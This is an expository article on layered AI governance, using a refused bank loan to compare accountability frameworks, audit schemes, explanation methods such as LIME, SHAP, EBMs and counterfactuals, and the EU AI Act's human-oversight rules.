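# Layered trust in AI governance: how internal explainability and external standards work together

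## Three levels of oversight and the terms they rest on

AI governance is the set of rules, practices and institutions that people use to direct the development and use of artificial intelligence and to answer for what it does. Writers commonly divide it into three layers. The people who build a system test it and record what they did. Their organisation checks their work. Outsiders such as auditors, insurers, regulators and courts then judge the organisation by standards it did not set. The inner layers supply explanations and records to the outer ones, which set requirements for them. Whether this arrangement gives anyone good reason to trust an AI system depends on what the explanations contain and who can act on them.

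Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. A statistical model turns her data into a score, the score falls below the bank's threshold, and the bank refuses her, citing insufficient credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) opens with a similar refusal. At least five people might want reasons for such a refusal, and the same reasons would not satisfy them all.

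The engineer who maintains the model wants to know which inputs lowered the score and whether one of them was wrong. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) notes that engineers often design explanation methods for this purpose, to find faults in accuracy, data, robustness or fairness. The engineer's manager has to decide whether the bank should rely on the model at all. An auditor examines thousands of other refusals as well as this one and checks whether the bank did what it claims in its documents. A regulator wants to know whether the refusals amount to unlawful discrimination, and whether the reasons in the letter are the real ones. The applicant wants to know what about her led to the refusal, whether the bank had her data right, and what would change the decision.

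These questions can have different correct answers for the same model. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) gives the example of a model that puts half its weight on income across all applicants, while credit history decides a particular application. The engineer who reports the first fact and the letter that cites the second are both correct. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing as Bank of England staff, concluded that no single way of explaining a complex model is enough, because the people asking want different types of explanation.

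### Why an explanation does not make anyone accountable

Transparency means openness about a system as a whole: its data, purpose, design, performance and use. Explainability is the narrower capacity to give a particular audience understandable reasons for a system's behaviour or for one of its outputs. A bank could publish its model's data sources and error rates without explaining any individual refusal, or give every applicant clear reasons while keeping the rest secret. Policy documents often treat the two as one. For example, the European Commission's expert group on AI listed explainable decisions under transparency in its 2019 guidelines, which *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance* (Choung, David and Seberger, 2023) summarises.

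Accountability is a relation between people or organisations. Most of the AI literature relies on a definition from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Bovens describes an actor who must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The consequences can be a fine, a veto or a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, because without it the actor has only provided information. Transparency is not enough either, since a bank can publish a great deal without any particular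 body being obliged to read it.

The refusal letter meets only part of that definition. The law may well require the bank to send it, and it does explain the refusal, at least in part. But the applicant cannot question the bank further, her opinion of the answer binds nobody, and nothing happens to the bank if the stated reason is false. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of accountability mechanisms for language models, calls explainability without accountability "description without judgement".

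Explanations that stay inside the bank have a different weakness. O'Shaughnessy, drawing on earlier work by Metcalf and colleagues, observes that when only developers use explanations, the developer is the actor who supplies the information, the forum that judges it and the decision-maker who chooses what to do next. Nobody outside can force a change, and the developer has a stake in the result.

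Stewart lists five ways in which a challenge to an algorithmic decision can fail. The person may get no reason, get a reason but no means of checking it, have evidence but nowhere to take it, face an appeal body with no criteria for deciding, or win without anyone correcting the error. Most research and regulation on explanation addresses only the first of these. Stewart then coded 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the 120 that had ended, claimants with some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and claimants without it succeeded in one of 11.

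Stewart warns that selection effects almost certainly explain this gap, and the method probably widens it. A claimant who could state a specific, testable complaint about the system counted as having partial access, so stronger cases tended to fall into that group. The sample also included consent decrees and settlements above $50,000, which count as successes by definition. The six cases against online platforms are a small group but more instructive. All six claimants had full access to the evidence but still lost, because a US statute shields platforms from liability.

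*No One to Blame* (2026) similarly identifies enforcing consequences as the critical bottleneck, based on interviews. It adds that some forums can work where others fail. Commercial secrecy blocks public scrutiny, for instance, but a body with legal powers to compel disclosure can still act. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) argues that judgements and sanctions should also lead to changes in the AI system itself. For the refused applicant, such changes may matter more than a fine, because she wants the bank to correct her record and score her again.

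### Fairness, trust and trustworthiness

In AI governance, fairness usually means that a system does not unjustifiably disadvantage people because of a characteristic such as sex or race. Testing for it requires choosing a measure, and the measures can conflict. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants from one group would repay a loan, and 50 of 100 from another. A lender who could predict repayment perfectly, and approved everyone who would repay and no one else, would treat all creditworthy applicants alike but approve 80% of one group and 50% of the other. To equalise the approval rates, the lender would have to turn away 30 good borrowers from the first group, lend to 30 people from the second who would default, or do some of each. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) points out that some definitions of fairness exclude one another and that choosing between them is a question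 of values. An auditor's finding of "no bias" therefore means little until the auditor names the measure and whoever chose it defends the choice.

Trust is a state of mind. Choung and colleagues define it, following organisational research, as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because one expects good intentions or behaviour from another. People base that expectation on the other party's competence, integrity and benevolence. Trustworthiness is the quality of deserving trust, and people can trust a system that lacks it. Choung and colleagues describe experiments in which simple interface cues suggesting that a machine was at work led users to expect accuracy and neutrality. An applicant who accepts a bank's refusal because "the computer decided" trusts the bank's model without any evidence about it. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, chose the word "trustworthy"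 because some trusted systems may not deserve trust.

### Shneiderman's fifteen recommendations

Ben Shneiderman is an American computer scientist known for his work on user interfaces. He wanted AI systems to be reliable, safe, and trusted, and his February 2020 draft tied reliability to technical practices, safety to management, and trust to independent oversight. By October he had developed this idea into a scheme that much later work builds on. *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists fifteen recommendations, five for each of three levels.

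The team level covers the people who build the system. They should keep audit trails with tools for analysing them, follow sound software engineering workflows, do verification and validation testing, test for bias, and build explainable user interfaces. The idea of an audit trail comes from civil aviation, where flight recorders let investigators reconstruct a crash or a near miss.

At the organisation level, the aim is a culture of safety. The recommendations are that leaders commit to safety, the organisation hires and trains for it, staff report failures and near misses extensively, internal review boards examine problems and future plans, and the organisation aligns its practice with industry standards.

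The industry level, called "trustworthy certification by independent oversight", covers outside bodies. Governments intervene and regulate, accounting firms conduct external audits, insurance companies compensate for AI failures, non-governmental and civil society organisations apply pressure, and professional organisations and research institutes develop guidelines.

Explainable interfaces sit at the team level and certification at the industry level, with management in between. None of the five industry recommendations concerns explanations as such, so people outside the bank will test whether its refusal letters are true only if auditors or regulators decide to look at them. Shneiderman approaches explanation as a designer. His lecture slides, *Human-Centered AI* (2022), contrast an after-the-fact report on a mortgage decision with a "prospective" interface, which is interactive and visual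 and aims to prevent confusion and surprise. An applicant who could try out different loan amounts before applying would have less need of a letter afterwards, but she would still have no one to complain to.

The same slides move government out of the industry level and into a fourth level of its own, leaving industry with four recommendations and the total at fifteen. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, describes the scheme with these four levels. The move makes sense in Bovens's terms, because a regulator can compel answers and impose penalties, whereas a professional association mostly relies on persuasion. The three-level version groups regulators with auditors and insurers as outside institutions.

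These are proposals, and the evidence for them comes largely from aviation, hospitals, building codes and financial audit rather than from AI. Shneiderman offered them as a basis for discussion that might lead to validated practices. Researchers have since developed some levels more than others. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) sorts its recommended practices by the three levels and names who uses each practice and whom it affects. It lists the people subject to AI decisions only among those affected, and at the industry level it does not list them at all. *Responsible AI Governance* (2024), a systematic review, found 19 proposals at the organisation level, eight at the national level and two at the international level. Only four of the 19 were clear about who should act and at what stage of development.

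### Other ways of dividing the layers

The word "layer" can mean several things. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022) observes that some schemes use layers to separate kinds of requirement and others use them to separate the time horizons of managers, while Shneiderman uses them to separate levels of action and leverage over the system. Two schemes with three layers each may therefore have very little in common.

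Choung and colleagues sort the parties to trust into three levels: governments, corporations and citizens. They expect corporations to bear most of the responsibility, under pressure from policy and public demand, and they assess the relations among the three by competence, integrity and benevolence. This is the only scheme of the four that gives ordinary people a level. Their role is diffuse, since they are expected to become literate about AI and demand better as a public, and Choung and colleagues concede that relying on citizens alone would be unrealistic and even unfair. The scheme does not separate the engineering team from the corporation, and it includes auditors and review boards only as possible tools, without a level of their own.

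Mökander and colleagues sort audits of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, into three levels according to what each examines. One company builds such a model and many others adapt it. If a bank used one to read loan files, a governance audit would examine the procedures of the company that built the model, a model audit would test the model's capabilities and limits before anyone adapted it, and an application audit would follow the bank's own tool in use. They separate the levels because some risks, such as poorly sourced training data, are easiest to catch before the model is adapted, while others appear only once the tool is used on real applicants. They leave open who should conduct the audits, and they omit governance audits of firms like the bank because the developers who build on these models are too numerous and scattered for such audits to be practical.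 The scheme also provides for few consequences, since governance audit reports go first to the model provider's management, usually stay unpublished, and leave any action to the provider.

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) divides the path from a legal principle to a certificate into five layers: laws, technical standards, standardised assessment procedures, tools and metrics, and certification. Governments are responsible for the laws, standards organisations for the standards and assessment procedures, researchers and industry for the tools and metrics, and developers and auditors for certification. In lending, for example, a law such as the EU AI Act requires certain systems to avoid bias, a standard lists the kinds of bias to look for, a procedure sets out how to test for them, a metric such as the difference in approval rates measures the bias, and a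 certifier confirms the result. When Agarwal and Nene traced fairness through these layers, they found plenty of law, principles and open-source tools, but very little independent certification.

Their scheme explicitly excludes companies' internal policies and risk management, so it can be used to identify a missing test procedure but does not cover a manager who ignores a test result. Shneiderman's scheme specifies who should hold the review meeting but not what measured value should concern them, so a bank would need parts of both.

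Policymakers divide the levels differently again. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), an analysis of supranational governance instruments, finds mechanisms at the levels of organisation, sector and society. Testing falls under the organisational level, and the engineering team has no level of its own. None of the four scholarly schemes gives the refused applicant a procedure for contesting a decision. Shneiderman's insurer, who pays out when a system fails, is about the closest they come.

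### What passes between the levels over a system's life

The layers connect at particular points in a system's life, from the first design meeting to shutdown. The table combines the audit trail that Mökander and colleagues recommend with Shneiderman's practices and Agarwal and Nene's five layers, and applies them to a lending model. The retirement row is an inference from the definition of accountability, since none of the four schemes includes a level or recommendation for that stage.

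| Stage | Evidence that passes outward | Demands that pass inward |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Intended purpose, specifications, reasons for the main choices | Legal limits on the use; named people responsible |
| Data | Where the data came from, whom it covers, how staff labelled it | Representative data; privacy rules |
| Training | Dated record of model versions, objectives and settings | Documented procedures that a reviewer can retrace |
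| Testing | Results for accuracy, robustness and group differences, with the metrics named | Standard test methods and thresholds; independent audit before release |
| Deployment | Known limitations for users; reasons for individual decisions | Certification, where law or customers require it; duties to give reasons |
| Monitoring | Decision logs, reports of failures and near misses, complaints | Continuing audit; correction of errors |
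| Retirement | Archived model, logs and past decisions | Retention for as long as people can appeal or sue |

How much evidence leaves the organisation depends on the auditor's access. Mökander and colleagues borrow a scale on which an auditor at the bottom sees only public information, one in the middle can work with the model itself, and one at the top sees everything the developer sees, including training data and internal processes. A governance audit needs the top level of access. It also needs confidentiality agreements, which may leave its auditors the least free to publish what they find. An outside tester without privileged access can publish freely but sees only the system's outputs.

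A test before release covers the model only as it stood on that day. Because developers update models and their surroundings change, Mökander and colleagues argue that one-off audits cannot give adequate assurance for language models and that some auditing must continue during use. Yet Agarwal and Nene found the outward channel weakest at the monitoring stage. They traced incident reporting through their five layers and found no common definition of an AI incident, no agreed way of grading severity and no certification. Organisations may log their failures internally but have little motive to share them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI incidents, relied on volunteers and staff to curate media reports by hand, so a failure that no journalist noticed would probably never reach it.

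A model can be retired because of the kind of drift that monitoring should catch. Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu outbreaks, did well at first but lost its accuracy because, as Shneiderman recounts, its programmers had not anticipated changes in search algorithms, users' behaviour and society. Google took the site down. A lender that withdraws a model still has obligations to the applicants it refused using that model. Bovens describes accountability as retrospective by nature, and an applicant may complain long after the model that scored her was withdrawn. If the lender has kept neither the model nor the inputs it used, no court or auditor can establish whether the reasons in her refusal letter were true.

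## How development teams explain a model's decisions

The reasons in a bank's refusal letter start with the team that built the bank's scoring model. The team can build an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output. Or it can build a more complicated model and run a separate procedure to estimate why the model gave a particular score. Researchers call the result of that procedure a post-hoc explanation.

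A small invented example helps to compare the main techniques. A lender's model scores applicants on their number of open credit accounts (feature A) and whether they have recently missed a payment (feature B). The lender approves anyone who scores 40 or more. A reference applicant, representing a typical customer, scores 50. The table shows the score as a real applicant's values replace the reference values.

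| Feature A (accounts) | Feature B (missed payment) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 50 |
| Applicant's | Reference | 60 |
| Reference | Applicant's | 40 |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 30 |

The real applicant scores 30, so the lender refuses her. Her many accounts would add 10 points for a customer with a clean record, but they subtract 10 for someone who has just missed a payment.

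### Models that a person can read

Short decision trees and brief lists of if-then rules are interpretable models. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a more powerful one. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, give its form as

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $\beta_0$ is a starting value, $f_j$ is the contribution of feature $j$ on its own, and $f_{ij}$ is the extra contribution of features $i$ and $j$ together. The link function $g$ relates the sum to the model's prediction, such as the probability of default.

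*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes how the training software works on one feature at a time. It fits a small decision tree to the remaining errors using only the first feature, updates the errors, and moves to the next feature. It cycles through the list many times, in steps so small that the order of the features hardly matters. Each feature ends up with a single curve that works as a lookup table. To score an applicant, the model looks up her value for each feature on its curve and adds the results.

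An EBM could reproduce the lender's model exactly. It would start at 50, add 10 for the accounts, subtract 10 for the missed payment, and subtract another 20 for the combination of the two. These four terms are the whole calculation, and they add up to 30.

The individual terms still need to be interpreted with care. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (John, 2025) points out that such models are non-identifiable in several ways, meaning that different sets of terms can fit equally well, and argues for restraint in calling them interpretable. In the example, the model could instead start at 70, subtract 10 for the accounts and 30 for the missed payment, and subtract 20 for customers who have neither. All four scores would stay the same, but the term for the accounts would change from +10 to −10. Software can use a convention to choose between the two versions, and anyone who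 reads one curve alone needs to know that convention.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) leaves the original model as it is and fits a simple model to its behaviour near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation as

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

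where $f$ is the original model, $x$ is the case and $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ around $x$, the function $\pi_x$ sets how much weight a sample gets according to its closeness to $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity.

The software makes thousands of altered copies of the applicant's record and gets the original model's score for each. It then fits a linear regression to those scores, giving the most weight to the copies that most resemble the real record. The regression uses a limited number of features, and its coefficients are the explanation.

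The analyst decides how close a case must be to the applicant's to count, and this choice can change the explanation. If a linear surrogate gives all four rows of the table equal weight, it assigns 0 to the accounts and −20 to the missed payment, and it predicts a score of 35 for the applicant instead of 30. If the analyst excludes the reference applicant as too distant, the surrogate assigns them −10 and −30 and predicts 30 exactly.

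LIME can expose faults that accuracy figures don't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94% of test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those messages belonged to the atheism class.

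### Dividing a score among its inputs

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) produces an attribution, an explanation that divides a model's output among its input features. It uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it jointly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players. The attribution for feature $i$ is

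$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the output the model would be expected to give if only the features in $S$ were known. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins $S$. The fraction sets the weights so that every order of adding the features counts equally.

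Two features can be added in two orders. Adding the accounts first raises the score from 50 to 60, while adding them second lowers it from 40 to 30. Their attribution is the average of +10 and −10, which is 0. The missed payment lowers the score by 10 points if added first and by 30 if added second, so its attribution is −20. The two attributions add up to the full drop from 50 to 30.

Lundberg and Lee call this last property local accuracy. They also require that a missing feature get an attribution of zero, and that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination of features. They proved that only the Shapley formula meets all three conditions.

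The proof applies only after the team has decided what a "missing" feature means, and the team can't derive that definition mathematically. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with a customer who also missed a payment and therefore scored 40. The accounts now get −10 and the missed payment gets 0.

Exact calculation also takes a lot of computing, because the number of subsets doubles with each feature and exceeds a million at 20 features. A common approximation, Kernel SHAP, scores a sample of subsets and estimates the attributions by weighted regression. It usually fills in missing features from other people's records as if the features were independent, so it can score a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

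### Searching for a change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) turns this into an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x_i, x')$$

The applicant's record is $x_i$, the altered record is $x'$, the model with its weights fixed is $f_w$, and the target score is $y'$. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises distance from the real record. The software solves for $x'$ repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ each time until the score is close enough to the target. The paper's suggested distance adds up the changes to each feature after dividing them by how much that feature typically varies, using the median absolute deviation:

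$$d(x_i, x') = \sum_{k \in F} \frac{|x_{i,k} - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

This distance favours solutions that change only a few features, which are easier to explain.

For the refused applicant, the target is 40. To keep the example simple, each feature has only the two values in the table, and both changes count as equally distant. Changing the accounts to the reference value gives exactly 40. Removing the missed payment gives 60, which also reverses the refusal but overshoots the target. The search therefore returns the accounts, the feature whose SHAP attribution was zero.

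Both results are correct. The attribution divides the 20-point gap between her and the reference applicant, averaging over a situation that is not hers, in which having many accounts helps. The counterfactual starts from her actual record, in which having many accounts hurts. If the lender copied only the largest attribution into its letter, she would learn about the missed payment, which she cannot undo, but not about the accounts she could close.

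Counterfactuals also depend on choices, such as how to measure the distance between the real case and the altered one. In the 2017 paper, a small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, a simple distance measure produced a counterfactual with an impossible grade average of 8.4. When the measure was adjusted for how widely each feature varied, the counterfactual had an average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. A single counterfactual may also involve a change the person cannot make, so the paper recommends offering several.

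### Measuring the quality of an explanation

Researchers judge explanations mainly by faithfulness, stability and complexity. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually did. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) divides it into three requirements: an explanation should include only features that influenced the output, include all of them, and cover the model's full rationale. Researchers usually test faithfulness by altering or removing features and checking whether the output changes most for those the explanation ranked highest.

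Stability, often called robustness, is the degree to which nearly identical inputs get similar explanations. A tester changes the input slightly many times and records the average or the largest change in the explanation. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) proposed a local Lipschitz measure, the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input within a small neighbourhood. Methods that rely on random sampling need a further check because their output can change between runs on the same record.

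Complexity is how widely an explanation spreads importance across the features. One measure is the entropy $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, where $p_j$ is feature $j$'s share of the total attribution. It is 0 when one feature has the whole share and $\ln n$ when $n$ features share equally. A low score is not always better. The SHAP explanation of the refusal scores 0 because it leaves out the accounts.

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, applied these metrics to 32 datasets and three types of model. They grouped the results by how well the models predicted. Among cases that every model classified correctly, average faithfulness across the groups ranged from 0.28 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP and from −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME, on a scale from −1 to 1. Feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its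 average and records the change in output, scored 0.81 to 0.94. Pereira and colleagues suspect that it scored so well because the test and the method work in almost the same way. A different faithfulness test barely separated the three methods, so a team that reports a "faithfulness score" has to name the test.

Sovrano and colleagues rated explanation methods as part of ranking them against legal duties. They gave SHAP 5 out of 5 for including only relevant features and 5 out of 5 for including all of them. They based these ratings on the literature, and the ratings apply to exact Shapley values. They warn that approximations such as Kernel SHAP can be less faithful, and the benchmark results are consistent with that warning.

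### What tests of explanation methods have found

Some early tests checked whether explanations depended on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, studied methods that highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a neural network. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. In another, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. An explanation of what a network has learned should change a great deal in both cases. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed the weight test because their maps barely changed no matter how much of the network was randomized. Their maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

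Later work weakened the case for using sanity checks to rank saliency methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images and the task, and that guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. Failing a check on a given task is still a good reason not to use a method for that task, but a method that passes may still produce incorrect maps.

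Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared explanation methods with each other in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial under one method and against it under another. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets, including one from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS dataset's seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for multiple defendants. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much better on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90, when both worked with whole regions of the picture.

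Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Explanation methods also disagree on credit models. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model and found that they shared eight of their top ten features but ranked features differently. LIME's top feature, outright home ownership, came eleventh under SHAP. This matters because a letter that lists the "main reasons" for a refusal depends on the ranking. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that their explainers agree, which would spare the team from choosing between them, although the explainers could still both be wrong.

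Tests of stability are harder to interpret. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) found that LIME and SHAP explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between nearby inputs for a two-layer neural network. Some of this variation may come from the model itself, since a faithful explanation may have to change abruptly where the model's output does. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proved that the smoother a model is, the tighter the limit on how much its SHAP explanations can vary between nearby inputs.

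The stability of an explanation also depends on the method. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) used three methods to explain the same neural network and scored the stability of each. On a standard dataset of US census records, LIME scored 17.77 and SHAP 13.50, while DeepLIFT, a method designed for neural networks, scored 85.03. Studies disagree about whether LIME or SHAP is more stable. In the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, LIME's explanations changed far less than Kernel SHAP's under small changes to the input. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021), which tested the methods on simple models whose workings were known, found LIME the least stable but the most accurate. Differences in settings probably explain some of the disagreement. Pereira and colleagues allowed each method only 200 samples per explanation, which is few for datasets with many features.

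The most careful recent test is Patel (2026), *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, which trained a model on the same census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel then froze the model and replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, using three, five or ten bands. Patel also re-ran each explanation method with nothing changed, to tell real effects from sampling noise.

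The predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of the 120 people tested, and overall accuracy barely moved. But for 45% to 94% of them, depending on the age bands used, the class stayed the same while SHAP's attribution for age shifted by more than it normally would between repeated runs. The shifts had a real basis, since the model was receiving a different age. Still, a routine choice in data preparation, which few people would record beside an explanation, can change how much a decision seems to depend on age. The top three features typically stayed the same, so a short list of reasons would have changed less than the attribution values.

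LIME had a different weakness in Patel's test. When both methods were re-run on unchanged records, LIME's age attribution moved about five times as much as Kernel SHAP's on a common scale. LIME's linear surrogates also typically accounted for only a little over half of the variation in the model's output near each person's record.

### The case for using only interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that teams should use interpretable models for such decisions instead of explaining complicated ones. She argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, the team could discard the model and use the explanation. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and nobody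 knows which cases those are.

That argument works best against surrogates that imitate a whole model. SHAP attributions always add up to the model's exact output, so they do not fail in this way. But they do lose information, as the zero for the refused applicant's accounts shows.

Rudin also objects that an explanation can predict a model's output well while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. ProPublica's model therefore could not establish how COMPAS worked, though COMPAS's results could still be unfair.

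Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model based on age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest about equally well. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong on a form that long, more than half of all forms will contain an error. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that a dataset often admits many models of nearly equal accuracy, known as the Rashomon set, and that some of them may be interpretable.

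Results for EBMs mostly support Rudin on tabular data. Nori and colleagues measured how well models ranked positive cases above negative ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The EBM scored 0.928 on the census income data, against 0.922 for XGBoost, a leading method that combines many decision trees. On credit-card fraud, the EBM scored 0.975 and XGBoost 0.981. The EBM's developers ran these tests themselves, with default settings, but *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* also cites tests in which EBMs performed comparably to XGBoost.

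The main reply is that an EBM can represent the interaction between accounts and missed payments because it involves only two features, but has more difficulty with an outcome that depends on five at once. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance where interactions among many features dominate, though they remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets.

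Interpretable models also have practical drawbacks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that models built to be as sparse as possible took significantly longer to train. EBMs were among the best methods for predicting quantities, and a dataset's characteristics indicated which method would do well there. The ranking was less predictable for classification, which includes approving or refusing a loan, so a team may have to try several methods. Rudin concedes that a company also cannot easily charge for each prediction from a three-rule model that anyone could copy.

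For some systems, development teams cannot avoid post-hoc explanation by choosing an interpretable model. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism of post-hoc methods but points out that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree.

Accurate interpretable models are possible because many different models can fit the same data well, but this also means that their explanations can differ. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) reports that additive models with similar accuracy can differ significantly in the patterns they show. An applicant may therefore get a true explanation of her rejection by one model, although an equally accurate model would have produced a different explanation or, in a borderline case, an approval.

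*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) expects interpretable models to do better where the company and the applicant have opposing interests, because a complicated model has no single "true reason" that could settle a dispute. However, its authors knew of no research that had tested interpretable models in such disputes. Even *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), which argues for keeping post-hoc methods, says the prevailing view of them is deeply pessimistic.

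For lending and similar decisions, the evidence favours building an interpretable model first and asking the team to show how much accuracy a more complicated one would add. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes uses may need a black box but had not come across such a use. For decisions based on tables of records, the published comparisons give little reason to assume that a new case will need one.

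### What a team can certify

A team can vouch for how it produced an explanation. It can record the method, settings, reference data and random seed so that others can reproduce the result. It can also re-run a sampling method to report how much the results vary, and measure how closely a LIME surrogate fits the model. Finally, it can test a method on models whose workings it already knows. *XAI-Units* (2025) supplies handcrafted models for this purpose, though a method that succeeds on them may still fail on the bank's own model.

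The team can check some claims exactly. It can feed a counterfactual back into the model and see whether the decision changes. With an EBM, it can list the terms and check that they add up to the score. SHAP attributions add up as well, and in Patel's 3,240 SHAP explanations the discrepancy never exceeded rounding error. But the method guarantees this, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual attributions are stable or useful.

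The team cannot certify that an attribution gives a complicated model's real reasons, because it normally has no independent list of those reasons to check the attribution against. O'Shaughnessy reports that in 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau raised a related concern, warning lenders that explanations based on "approximate models" might not be accurate enough for refusal letters. Counterfactuals also cannot rule out a feature's influence by leaving it unchanged. If a counterfactual changes the applicant's race, the model's treatment of her depends on race, but the 2017 counterfactual paper warns that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

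All these explanations describe the model and may be poor guides to what happens outside it. The team can certify that its current model would score the refused applicant at 40 if her accounts were at the reference value, but not that closing accounts would make her more likely to repay or that the bank will still use the same model when she reapplies.

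## Whether explanations help the people who oversee decisions

A lender can have a loan officer review the model's score before the final decision. The officer sees the refused applicant's score of 30, perhaps with a list of the features that lowered it, and can accept the refusal, reverse it, or stop using the model and report a fault. Researchers can test how well people do this. A good overseer reverses the model's wrong outputs and accepts the right ones, so an explanation helps to the extent that it makes the officer better at telling them apart.

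### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment. The European Commission's *Article 14* text, consolidated in July 2026, requires the provider that develops such a system to supply it in a form that lets the overseer understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and stop the system safely. Explanations are relevant to interpreting output, where the text mentions the "tools and methods available".

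Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The bank, as deployer, has its own duty under Article 26(2) to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

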